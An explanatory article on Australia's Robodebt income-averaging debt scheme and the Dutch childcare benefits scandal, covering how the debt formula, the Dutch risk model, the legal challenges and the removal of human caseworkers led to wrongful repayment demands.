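# Automated welfare decisions in Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

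## The two benefit systems and what happened in each

Under the programme commonly known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. It calculated many of these debts by income averaging, which meant dividing a person's income for a year, or for a period of employment, equally among the fortnights and treating the result as what the person had earned in each one. The government later admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, took place over much of the same decade. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) recounts how the Dutch Tax Administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The agency's repayment demands could easily reach tens of thousands of euros.

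The software did different work in the two cases, which are often cited together as examples of algorithms that harmed benefit recipients. In Australia, it calculated the debt by comparing two sets of records and produced a demand for payment if the person gave no acceptable explanation. In the Netherlands, the risk classification model scored applications by their estimated chance of being incorrect, and civil servants then examined the high-scoring ones by hand. A Dutch official therefore reviewed the case before any demand for money, whereas in Australia often nobody did. The Dutch score could still cause harm by itself because, according to Amnesty International, parents' payments stopped as soon as they were selected.

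### Income support in Australia

Australia pays income support to people who are, for example, out of work, studying, ill, caring for someone or past working age. During the Robodebt years, the Department of Human Services (DHS) made these payments through its agency Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. DHS has since become Services Australia.

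A person's payment for each fortnight depends partly on what they earn in that fortnight. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of the Robodebt class action in 2021, it explained that the income tests had applied to fortnightly income since July 2010 and that recipients had to report their income to Centrelink every fortnight. A casual worker with a full roster in one fortnight and no shifts in the next may get a reduced payment, or none, for the first and the full rate for the second, because her earnings in the first do not reduce her payment for the second. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), it explained that the payments exist to support people in the periods when they need it, so someone who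 earns little or nothing in a given fortnight should get help then.

An overpayment is any amount the agency paid beyond what the person was entitled to. Under the Social Security Act, the person owes that amount to the government. Overpayments can happen without any dishonesty. Earnings can be irregular, and an employer's pay period may not match the Centrelink fortnight, so even a careful person sometimes reports the wrong figure. The government routinely recovered overpayments long before Robodebt.

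DHS looked for overpayments through data matching, which means comparing two agencies' records to find discrepancies. It compared the wages employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office, known as PAYG ("pay as you go") income, with what recipients had told Centrelink. Employers report a total for a period and need not specify that period more precisely than the financial year, so the total doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but establishing a debt requires better evidence.

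DHS had worked in roughly that way. Each year it selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, and compliance officers reviewed them. The Royal Commission thought the officers had probably already found most of the overpaid money that could be found. If so, the savings expected from Robodebt may never have been realistic.

### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

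Dutch childcare benefit (*kinderopvangtoeslag*) reimburses part of what parents pay to a registered childcare provider. Parents qualify if they live legally in the Netherlands and work or study. The state's share depends on family income. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a low-income household could get back up to 96 per cent of its costs and a high-income household 33.3 per cent. The Tax Administration (Belastingdienst) ran the scheme through its Benefits office (Toeslagen), which both paid the money and checked the claims.

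The office pays first and calculates the true entitlement later. BOinK, an association of parents who use childcare, tells parents that the monthly payment is an advance based on an estimate for the year. If a parent gets a pay rise in May or drops a day of childcare in September and does not report it, the advance will be wrong. According to a Belastingdienst leaflet, the office makes a final calculation after the year ends, when it knows the actual annual income and the hours of care used. Parents who received too little get the rest, and parents who received too much repay the excess. This design is still in place, and the Belastingdienst's *Op 24 juni start definitieve berekening toeslagen* shows tax advisers how to check their clients' final calculations for 2024. A considerable share of parents end up owing money, sometimes several thousand euros.

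The government gazette, the Staatscourant (2019), gives an example in which a childcare provider bills a parent €10,000 for the year. The parent receives 90 per cent of this, €9,000, in advances and must pay the remaining €1,000 herself, but she pays the provider only €9,500 in total. Under the gazette's proportional rule, the office recalculates the benefit as 90 per cent of €9,500, or €8,550, and the parent repays €450. During the scandal, the office had applied an all-or-nothing rule to such shortfalls and could reclaim the entire €9,000.

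The two countries' benefits differed but shared a weakness. Both agencies paid people based on information that might later prove wrong, and both could reclaim any overpayment. A letter asking for money did not by itself mean that anything had gone wrong. The Dutch risk was larger in one respect, because the advance covered a year of costs and the family had already passed the money on to a childcare provider. The poorest families received the highest percentage of their costs, so they had the most to repay if the office withdrew the whole benefit.

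### Who has to prove it

Whether such a demand is fair depends a good deal on who has the burden of proof. That party has to establish a disputed fact, and loses if nobody can. In a dispute about wages from five years ago, both sides often have incomplete records because the payslips are gone or the employer has closed. The recipient then owes nothing if the agency has the burden, but has to pay if the burden is hers.

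In practice, both programmes put the burden of proof on the citizen. Robodebt letters told people that their reported income differed from the tax office's figure and required them to confirm or correct it. People who did not reply, or whose evidence DHS found insufficient, could end up with a debt. The Dutch office asked selected parents for additional evidence of their entitlement. Amnesty International found that parents who tried to find out what was missing often got no answer.

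### Robodebt from 2015 to 2019

DHS officials put the idea to ministers in February 2015. A Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved it on 25 March, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission. In May the government included it in the 2015–16 budget, in a package that it expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years. The initial target was 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, far more than the previous 20,000 files a year. Later budget updates extended the programme to income from as recently as 2017–18.

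Sources give different starting dates because the programme began small. The abstract of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015, a month before the budget, while the Federal Court puts the start at about 1 July. In that first year staff handled the cases manually. The automated online version, the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), had a limited release in July 2016 and a full one in September. DHS now sent 20,000 notifications a week, whereas the last batch of the trial had involved around 1,000 people.

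In December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian media carried many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, many of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS paused the OCI in January and resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April that it met legal and policy requirements. The programme continued under two further names, "Employment Income Confirmation" and "Check and Update Past Income", according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

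Robodebt ended through the courts, after two recipients, Masterton and Amato, brought separate Federal Court cases in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the Department of Human Services would no longer raise debts solely on that data, and a class action began the same day. Eight days later the government consented to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid. In May 2020 it promised refunds.

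### The Dutch affair from 2005 to 2021

The Dutch parliament created the legal framework for childcare benefit in 2005. Welfare fraud had been a prominent political theme for the previous two decades, and enforcement had grown steadily stricter. The Tax Administration applied the same strict approach to childcare benefit. From 2011 the government tightened this approach again, with highly automated enforcement that left officials little or no room to consider a family's circumstances.

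In 2013 the Tax Administration adopted the risk classification model. It also had to show that it was recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods. Amnesty International saw this as an incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. The model was one of several ways people came under suspicion. The Tax Administration also kept a register of people it suspected of fraud and investigated whole groups of parents linked to a single childcare agency.

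Warnings about the Dutch benefits system came several years before any political consequences. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies, including the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned that the system's design could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The wider public learned of the affair in 2018. Parliament appointed an investigation committee in July 2020, and the committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

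### How many people and how much money

The most careful Australian count comes from the class action. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) gives the following approximate numbers, which are easy to confuse.

| People | What the number counts |
| --- | --- |
| 433,000 | People with debts that rested wholly or partly on averaged tax data |
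| 381,000 | Those among the 433,000 from whom the government recovered money |
| 13,000 | People who first had an averaged debt, then a new calculation from payslips or bank statements, and who had paid more than they turned out to owe |
| 202,000 | Other people in the class, whose final debts came from payslips, bank statements or other information they had supplied |
| 648,000 | The whole class |

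The first, third and fourth rows add up to the last, so the 433,000 excludes people whose averaged debt DHS later replaced with one calculated from payslips. At least 446,000 people therefore had an averaged debt at some point, and the true number is probably higher because some of the 202,000 did too.

Other published figures measure different things. When the government announced its refunds in May 2020, it said they covered 470,000 debts, which The New Daily (2020) linked to about 373,000 people, because some had more than one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a media statement of July 2023, referred to more than 500,000 victims without explaining whom he included. His figure falls between the 433,000 and the size of the whole class, so it matches neither.

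The government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against 433,000 people, roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, roughly A$1,970 each. The Royal Commission gives slightly lower totals of A$1.751 billion written off and A$746 million refunded. On top of the refunds, the 2021 settlement provided A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. A second settlement provides up to A$548.5 million more, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

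The Dutch figures are less certain. Amnesty International wrote in October 2021 that nobody knew exactly how many parents the affair had affected. By June 2021, 42,000 had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of those had received compensation of €30,000, or more if their financial loss was greater. Both figures were likely to change as the government worked through the claims. Neither shows how many parents the risk classification model selected. Some of the 42,000 will have come under suspicion in other ways, so the total is not a count of people harmed by an algorithm.

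## How Robodebt turned yearly income into a debt

After DHS averaged a person's wages, it used the average to recalculate their past payments. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, and its errors follow a pattern.

### From tax records to a letter

Each financial year DHS sent the Australian Taxation Office a file of everyone who had received income support, with their names, dates of birth and past addresses. The tax office looked up the same people and sent back what their employers had reported paying them. According to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, DHS then cleaned the data, ignored trivial differences such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in an employer's name, and dropped discrepancies below a minimum size. This left roughly 300,000 likely overpayments a year, which DHS ranked by risk, using how long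 the person had been on benefit that year and the size of the discrepancy.

Glenn was satisfied that Robodebt had not altered this matching and selection. Robodebt did increase the number of cases DHS pursued and reduce the evidence it needed to turn a discrepancy into a debt. Staff already reviewed 20,000 files a year. They took on another 100,000 from July 2015, and from July 2016 DHS released all the remaining files into the automated OCI.

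Comparing totals could produce a discrepancy even when a person had reported everything correctly. The most detailed account of how the system worked is in Charley Brumby-Rendell's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), which Victoria Legal Aid filed for a recipient challenging her debt. The submissions present one side's case, but their description of the version that ran from February 2017 is based largely on facts both sides had agreed. If someone had been on benefit for a quarter of the year, DHS took a quarter of her annual wages and compared that with what she had reported. Suppose a woman worked for nine months, lost her job and then claimed benefit for three. She would have correctly reported no earnings, but a quarter of her wages would still have appeared to be unreported.

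### The formula

If the person did not reply to the letter about the discrepancy, or accepted the tax office's figure, DHS averaged her wages. If she entered earnings for only some of the fortnights, the system spread the balance over the others. DHS could also use the tax data when it found her figures implausible and she could not verify them. The OCI's designers excluded from the averaging any fortnights for which DHS had already verified the income, for instance from payslips.

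The calculation then ran as follows:

1. Averaged income = wages the employer reported ÷ days in the employment period × 14
2. Recalculated benefit = the benefit payable to someone with that income in a fortnight
3. Overpayment = benefit actually paid for the fortnight − recalculated benefit
4. Debt = the overpayments added up over the fortnights on benefit
5. Demand = debt × 1.10, if DHS added its 10 per cent recovery fee

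On one line, this is:

Demand = 1.10 × Σ [P − B(14 × Y ÷ D)]

Here Y is the wages, D is the number of days in the employment period, P is the benefit paid for a fortnight, and B(x) is the benefit payable on a fortnightly income of x. The sum (Σ) runs over the fortnights on benefit.

The income the person reported at the time enters the formula only through P, because DHS had used it to set the original payment. DHS then replaced the reported income with the averaged figure. According to Brumby-Rendell, DHS told its staff that averaged tax data could be "suitable information" about a person's income, but that the person's own earlier reports could not, unless DHS had verified them. If the provisional debt exceeded $50, staff checked the person's record for an explanation. If they found none and could not get one from the person, they raised the debt.

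By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the OCI, had debts calculated from averaged earnings. These are DHS's own figures, cited in the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

### The employer's dates

The income assigned to each fortnight depends on D, the length of the employment period. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the method as assigning one twenty-sixth of the annual wages to each fortnight, which is right when the employer reported a full year. Otherwise, DHS divided the wages by whatever period the employer had reported.

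Ms H, as Glenn calls one of the people who complained to the Ombudsman, left a job in November 2010 when she moved away, and told Centrelink so when she claimed benefit. Her employer's return covered the whole of 2010–11, so the OCI averaged her pay across the entire year, including months when she no longer worked there. Averaging could still produce errors when the employer's dates were accurate. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday break. The employer may report a single period from the first day to the last, and averaging then assigns wages to the long gaps when the student wasn't working.

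### False debts and missed debts

In this simplified example, the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, when she is not on benefit. For the other 13 she earns nothing and receives the full $550 a fortnight. She reports all of this correctly and owes nothing.

Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year. DHS divides this over 26 fortnights, giving $1,000 each. On $1,000 the benefit falls by half of $900, or $450, so DHS concludes that she should have received $100 instead of $550. Over 13 fortnights on benefit the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, and the fee raises it to $6,435. Even before the fee, DHS would be reclaiming more than 80 per cent of the benefit she received.

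If her 13 working fortnights had been consecutive and the employer had reported the exact dates, the same formula would have correctly found no debt. It would have averaged her income to $2,000 a fortnight and applied that figure only to fortnights when she was off benefit. If she had worked every second fortnight, exact start and finish dates would still have spanned almost the whole year, and most of the false debt would have remained.

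Averaging can also miss a real debt. A person on benefit all year might earn $200 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and report none of it. She may earn $100 a fortnight before her benefit falls, so in each working fortnight she is overpaid by half of the remaining $100, or $50, and she owes $650 in total. But her wages of $2,600 average $100 a fortnight over the year, so the calculated debt is zero.

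Both errors occur because averaging moves income between fortnights. It creates a false debt when it moves wages from a fortnight in which a person received no benefit into one in which she did. This can affect even someone who stays registered for benefit all year, if she earns so much in some fortnights that her payment for them is nil. Averaging can also hide a real debt by spreading a short period of earnings over so many fortnights that the amount in each falls below the threshold. Neither error occurs when earnings are steady. Someone who earns an unreported $300 in every fortnight of a year on benefit owes $2,600, and averaging gives the same figure.

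Glenn accepted that averaging favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. Five of his case studies show how large the overstatement could be. DHS reassessed each of these debts after the person contacted it, in most cases with payslips or other details of their earnings.

| Person | Circumstances | Averaged debt | After reassessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms H | Employer reported a full year, but she had left in November | $5,874.53 | $0 |
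| Ms C | Student with casual jobs for several employers | $4,386.09 | $507.55 |
| Mr S | Casual security guard who claimed only when he had no work | $3,777.43 | $0 |
| Ms D | Casual worker with three employers | $2,203.24 | $332.21 |
| Ms B | On benefit for six weeks before starting a full-time job | $1,441.64 | $267.51 |

The five debts fell by about 94 per cent in total. These people had complained to the Ombudsman, so they are not a representative sample, but their working lives were ordinary for people on income support.

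Mismatched employer names caused errors as well as averaging. If someone had reported wages from "Maccas" and the tax office listed the employer as McDonald's, the system could fail to match the two as the same job. The Royal Commission found that such failures led DHS to count earnings twice. Previously, a compliance officer could have resolved the mismatch by looking up the business or asking the recipient.

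### How steady recipients' earnings were

The harm from averaging depended on how many recipients had steady earnings. The Royal Commission asked Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, to examine this. His *Report to the Robodebt Royal Commission*, published in March 2023, used Department of Social Services (DSS) records on people who received any of five payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Recipients of those payments made up about 91 per cent of the people DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

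Very few people with earnings while on benefits had the stable income that averaging assumes. In an article that Austaxpolicy republished from The Conversation, Whiteford reported that among people with earnings, under 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over a financial year. The share was around 5 per cent for Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, and for Austudy, which supports students, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parents. In most of these groups, more than 90 per cent of people with uneven incomes had periods when their fortnightly income was over $100 away from their average, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it was over $200 away. Under the stylised rules above, a $200 difference changes a fortnight's benefit by up to $100.

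Casual work explains much of this. Whiteford cites official statistics from 2014 in which nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week, and about 53 per cent had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during that year there were about 500,000 entries to the payment and 325,000 exits. Averaging was also a problem for students, because the Australian tax year begins in July and the academic year begins early in the calendar year. If a person works full-time until December and then starts a course, she earns her wages for the tax year before she becomes a student, but averaging assigns half of them to her months of study.

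Whiteford's figures refute the assumption behind averaging, but they can't be used to work out how many debts were wrong, because someone with irregular earnings could also have misreported them and owed money. Between 20 and 40 per cent of Newstart and Youth Allowance recipients had earnings while on benefit. The rest were still at risk of a wrong debt if they had worked earlier or later in the same financial year, as in the first stylised example.

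The method DHS adopted was least accurate for people with irregular work, even though governments had long encouraged recipients to do that work. Whiteford counted more than 20 amendments to social security law since 1980 that promoted part-time and casual work. Some let people build up credits when they earned little and use them to keep more of their benefit when they found a few shifts.

### Why the law required fortnightly evidence

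The method was hard to reconcile with the Social Security Act 1991. To calculate Austudy, for example, DHS started with the maximum payment for a fortnight and subtracted an amount that depended mainly on the person's income in that fortnight. With some exceptions, income counted in the fortnight in which the person first earned, derived or received it. Under a separate provision, a past payment became a debt "if, and only if" the law made it one, which in these cases meant that the person had not been entitled to the money.

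To establish a debt, therefore, an official needed evidence of the person's income in the particular fortnights for which DHS had paid benefit. A yearly total cannot provide this by itself. Wages of $26,000 could mean $1,000 every fortnight, $2,000 every second fortnight, or many other patterns. Only some of these patterns would mean that the person had been overpaid, and the total does not show which one occurred. For a student or a casual worker, even earnings across the year are among the least likely.

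Brumby-Rendell added two arguments from the structure of the Act. Parliament had allowed DHS to spread income over a longer period in certain cases, such as some lump sums, but had expressly left earnings from work out of the lump-sum rule. It had also given the agency power to demand records from employers and banks, so the agency did not need to guess. Timing caused a smaller mismatch, because the tax data recorded wages in the year the employer paid them, while recipients had to report them for the fortnight in which they earned them. Pay for work in late June could therefore appear in the following year's total.

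These were one party's submissions, and no judge had to rule on them because the government conceded that case, brought by Deanna Amato, in November 2019. But the court orders both sides agreed to adopted the central point. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the orders recorded that the decision-maker had no probative material to support the assumption that income was the same every fortnight.

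Averaging could still be lawful in some cases. When the Federal Court of Australia approved the class action settlement in 2021, it declared that a debt decision was invalid if DHS had relied solely on averaged tax data to assume that someone earned more than she had reported, with no evidence that she had probably earned a constant fortnightly wage and no other evidence for the assumption. An employer's letter confirming a fixed salary could have provided that evidence.

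DHS had used averaging for decades, but the Royal Commission's report, quoted in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, says officials used it "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. Before DHS automated the calculation, its internal guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried every possible means of finding the actual income. They also warned that the result might be wrong if a person's income had varied greatly or they had worked for only part of the year. DSS lawyers raised concerns about the legal basis for averaging in 2014.

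### The recovery fee

The last step in the formula, the 10 per cent fee, required proof of more than an overpayment. Under the Act, the fee applied if the debt arose because the person had refused or failed to provide information about her income, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. It did not apply if she had a reasonable excuse.

In the OCI's first months, the system added the fee automatically when a person did not respond. DHS asked those who did go online whether personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income correctly, and the system added the fee if they answered no. DHS asked this before telling them that they had a debt, so a person who believed she had reported everything properly would naturally have answered no. Glenn pointed out that a human official looking at the file might have found a good reason to waive the fee, for instance that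 the person had declared the income and Centrelink had failed to record it.

DHS softened the rule for charging the fee in early 2017, after Glenn's office raised concerns. Glenn's report is inconsistent about how far the change went. According to one passage, DHS stopped automatically charging the fee to people who had not been in contact. According to another, it continued to charge them if it had asked for an excuse and received none. The later instructions that Brumby-Rendell describes still required staff to add the fee when a person had failed to provide information for the review.

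The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for the fee when designing the programme. Later legal advice within the government seems to have been based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this assumption extraordinary. It was also circular, because it inferred fault from a debt that existed only if the estimate was right. The government conceded in Amato's case that the fee was unlawful as well.

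### The "20 per cent error rate"

In April 2017, Glenn rejected public claims that the OCI had a 20 per cent error rate. He explained that 20 per cent was the share of people who received a letter about a discrepancy and, after giving an explanation, turned out to have no debt. DHS had not yet demanded any money from them. He thought it entirely reasonable for the agency to ask for an explanation, and noted that the older manual process had produced similar results. Under that process, DHS dropped 17.23 per cent of discrepancies in 2007–08 and 25.5 per cent in 2009–10 after contacting the person.

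Glenn was right that a letter that leads to no debt is different from a wrong debt. The 20 per cent figure gives a rough idea of how often people managed to provide an innocent explanation for a discrepancy, but it is of very little use for assessing the remaining 80 per cent, where the wrong debts would be. People who never saw the letter could not explain anything, so their averaged debts counted as debts. In the 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people had contacted DHS after the first letter. A debt that was far too high also counted as a debt. Ms D owed $332.21, not $2,203.24, but even after the correction she would not have been among the 20 per cent.

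The comparison with the manual process is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Before Robodebt, an officer who could not get payslips from the recipient would ask the employer for payroll records. The remaining debts were generally based on fortnightly figures, whereas most of those under the OCI were based on averages. The two processes could therefore drop similar shares of cases but have very different error rates among the rest.

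There is also reason to think the share of cases ending without a debt should have risen, because the manual process had dealt with the riskiest files and the OCI took the rest. Glenn observed in a footnote that more of these remaining discrepancies might turn out not to be debts. In the pilot, about 30 per cent of cases had ended without one. If DHS was now checking weaker cases and still dropping only about 20 per cent of them, it may have been failing to recognise some of the people who owed nothing.

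None of this gives the true error rate, which could be higher or lower than the 20 per cent. Glenn asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it had not. He concluded that DHS could not know how many debts were wrong or by how much, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had not replied to the first letter.

Yet he also said he was satisfied that the OCI's debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". The arithmetic was accurate, but calling the debts accurate assumed that a yearly total was enough to establish someone's income in a given fortnight, which was the point in dispute. The government eventually cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, which it could do without working out what each person had really owed.

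## How the Australian caseworker was taken out of the process

For decades before Robodebt, Australian social security agencies averaged people's wages only occasionally, because a compliance officer first tried to find out what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. In July 2015 DHS stopped its officers from searching employers' records for evidence of these earnings, and a year later it began to hand most of their remaining work to software.

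### What a compliance officer did

Glenn describes the manual process in an appendix to his 2017 report. Officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 riskiest files each year and contacted the person if something needed explaining. If an overpayment still seemed possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof of income. DHS could suspend or cancel a current recipient's payment if she ignored the notice. A former recipient who ignored it could go to prison for up to 12 months, unless she had been unable to comply or had a reasonable excuse.

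If the person sent nothing, or not enough, the officer used DHS's legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. If the employer could not help, DHS tried other third parties. The officer then entered the figures into a program called Multical, which calculated any overpayment, so the arithmetic was already automated before Robodebt. The officer's job was to find the right figures and judge whether they showed a debt.

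Before Robodebt, when a person did not reply, the officer contacted her employer. The officer could average her wages only if that and every other means of finding her actual income failed. Under Robodebt, when a person did not reply, DHS averaged her wages without taking those steps first.

The manual process was slow, and DHS lacked the resources to apply it to every discrepancy. In a November 2014 email that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, DHS manager Jan Bailey put the department's capacity at about 30,000 reviews that year. The tax data for 2013–14 alone had produced discrepancies for 260,000 people. DHS had been storing its matches since 2010–11, and by October 2014 it counted 866,857 unreviewed files from three financial years. At 30,000 a year, they would have taken nearly 29 years to clear.

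### The proposal to skip verification

The alternative came from DHS's own compliance branch. Early in 2014 Jason Ryman, a director there, asked his leadership team for ways to modernise the work. In a paper that March, branch staff suggested that DHS send people the tax office's figures and apply those figures to their records if they didn't phone.

Ryman asked colleagues why DHS needed to verify data from a trusted third party at all. In the same email he noted that for earnings, DHS would have to make assumptions about "smoothing income over an extended period". This was the idea's weak point, because officers had been contacting employers to find out when the person had earned the money as well as to check the yearly total.

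By November, Bailey was describing an automated debt calculation that would use tax data "without verification from employers". DHS would still review the riskiest cases the old way and use the new method for the rest. This plan would have required less evidence in the cases where DHS had the least reason to suspect an overpayment.

Officials also presented the change as deregulation, because recipients and employers would have to provide fewer documents. This benefited employers, who no longer received requests from DHS. But a recipient with irregular earnings still needed the documents to avoid an averaged debt, and now had to obtain them herself.

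### Why the savings depended on volume

In January 2015 DHS estimated that reviewing all 866,857 cases over four years would bring in A$1.2 billion before costs. The estimate had fallen to A$1.1 billion by the time the proposal went to Cabinet. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times, this measure accounted for most of the A$1.7 billion the government expected from its whole package.

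A forecast of A$1.1 billion is about A$1,270 per review. At that rate, 30,000 manual reviews a year for four years would have brought in roughly A$150 million. The riskiest cases would probably have yielded more than the average, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. DHS could have hired more officers, but their wages would have reduced the net saving.

DHS told Glenn that it expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. Once the OCI was fully running, DHS started about as many cases each week as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

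Glenn lists four main sources of efficiency: DHS would stop using its powers to get information from employers and other third parties, the system would send the letters automatically, much of the calculation would move online, and recipients would enter their own data. Automatic letters and online forms would not have been enough if officers had still needed to get information from third parties. In the 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not contact DHS after the first letter. At the same rate in 2016–17, officers following the old rules would have had to pursue employers' records for about 470,000 people.

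There were good reasons to check more than the riskiest 20,000 files. Some of the others must have contained real overpayments, and it is hard to defend recovering money from one person while never checking another with a similar discrepancy. But the forecast savings depended on a large share of discrepancies becoming debts, and averaging helped to produce that result. In one internal analysis from late 2014, averaging produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of the 2010–11 cases. In another, DHS staff recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. Part of the predicted saving may therefore have come from the method's errors.

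The Royal Commission later recommended that the departments document the assumptions and data behind such forecasts and give them to the Department of Finance to test.

### The pilot that came after approval

Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, took the proposal to Cabinet. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) pointed out that the submission had included a pilot to identify any problems before the programme began.

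The pilot could not be much of a safeguard on the timetable DHS followed. Cabinet's spending committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April, although Glenn places it before the government's approval. When DHS completed its final report on the pilot on 25 August, its staff had already been applying the new approach to a much larger group for eight weeks.

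The pilot had two phases, and staff handled both. In the first, DHS took 1,000 people from a random sample of those with debts for 2010–11. Staff at one site averaged each person's earnings before contacting them, while staff at a second site did so during the phone call. The second phase covered 1,600 people from various risk categories over three years. Contact-centre staff calculated most debts during the call and sent those that needed Multical to a separate processing team.

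Almost 70 per cent of the reviews produced a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546. That is about A$1,770 per review, well above the forecast of A$1,270. A manager interested in savings could easily have taken this as good news, although raising a debt does not guarantee that the money will be recovered.

Only 40 per cent of people contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's data, so DHS had no new fortnightly figures from the person in about 80 per cent of cases. The Royal Commission called the results alarming. It warned, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that 60 per cent of reviews at full scale could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

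That 60 per cent is the share of people who did not make contact, so the estimate assumes that all of them ended up with a debt, which the results Glenn lists do not establish. But the estimate also leaves out people who phoned and accepted the tax data, some of whom would have had averaged debts. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the pilot gave DHS good reason to expect that most people would not provide the evidence needed to calculate their debts accurately.

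DHS also recorded that appeals were below the normal rate, at 45, or about 2 per cent. Nine people withdrew their appeals after DHS explained the debt further. By the time of the pilot report, reviewing officers had decided eight appeals and changed the outcome in seven. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, and eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate from. The low number of appeals is poor evidence that the debts were right, since most people had not responded to the first letter.

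### Staff apply the new rules by hand

From 1 July 2015, officers worked through another 100,000 cases in what Glenn calls the interim process, manually applying the approach that DHS was building into the OCI.

Officers no longer asked employers for records when calculating a debt. DHS also replaced the legal notice with an ordinary letter. In the letter, DHS asked the person to phone the compliance team and warned that it would use the tax office's information if she did not make contact within 21 days. If she did not reply or gave an incomplete answer, an officer averaged her wages.

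The biggest change in the standard of evidence therefore came a year before the automated system. An official still handled every file, but had instructions to skip the step that would have revealed the person's fortnightly earnings. Having an official involved did little to protect someone who had moved house and never saw the letter.

Glenn notes that everyone who responded during this stage spoke by phone to a compliance officer, who could listen to their explanation, make a judgment, tell them what to do and enter the information for them. He thought DHS's project managers had failed to recognise how much difference this made. The process worked tolerably well with an officer on the phone, but that did not prove the same people could manage it alone on a website.

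### Full automation in 2016

DHS released about 1,000 cases into the OCI in July 2016 and began the full rollout in September. The Royal Commission found that DHS had not properly evaluated either the pilot or the interim process, and that nobody had done user testing on the screens where recipients would have to respond. DHS had planned that testing for 2017.

The system now sent the first letter and, if the person did not go online, a reminder. If she still did not respond, it averaged her wages, calculated the debt and issued the debt notice. Recovery could then begin. No officer had to look at the case at any point.

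People who did go online entered their employers, pay amounts and dates themselves. The OCI checked their entries against preset limits on what it could accept without further proof. When it could not accept the evidence, it generated an "error" for an officer to review. The officer either corrected the problem and returned the case to the system or assessed the evidence manually. Officers still exercised some judgment, but mainly in the cases that the software passed to them. Glenn was initially concerned that DHS had set the threshold for passing cases to officers too high.

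DHS also made officers hard to reach. According to the Royal Commission, the staff who set up the system deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Many people phoned Centrelink's general lines instead, where they waited a long time and staff often did not know how the OCI worked. The compliance officers themselves had trouble with the system, which sometimes deleted income that people had previously declared.

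In January 2017 a Centrelink employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the OCI's results against evidence that the person or an employer had already provided. The responsible minister's office publicly dismissed the allegations as incorrect, but DHS introduced a manual check. The Royal Commission took this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

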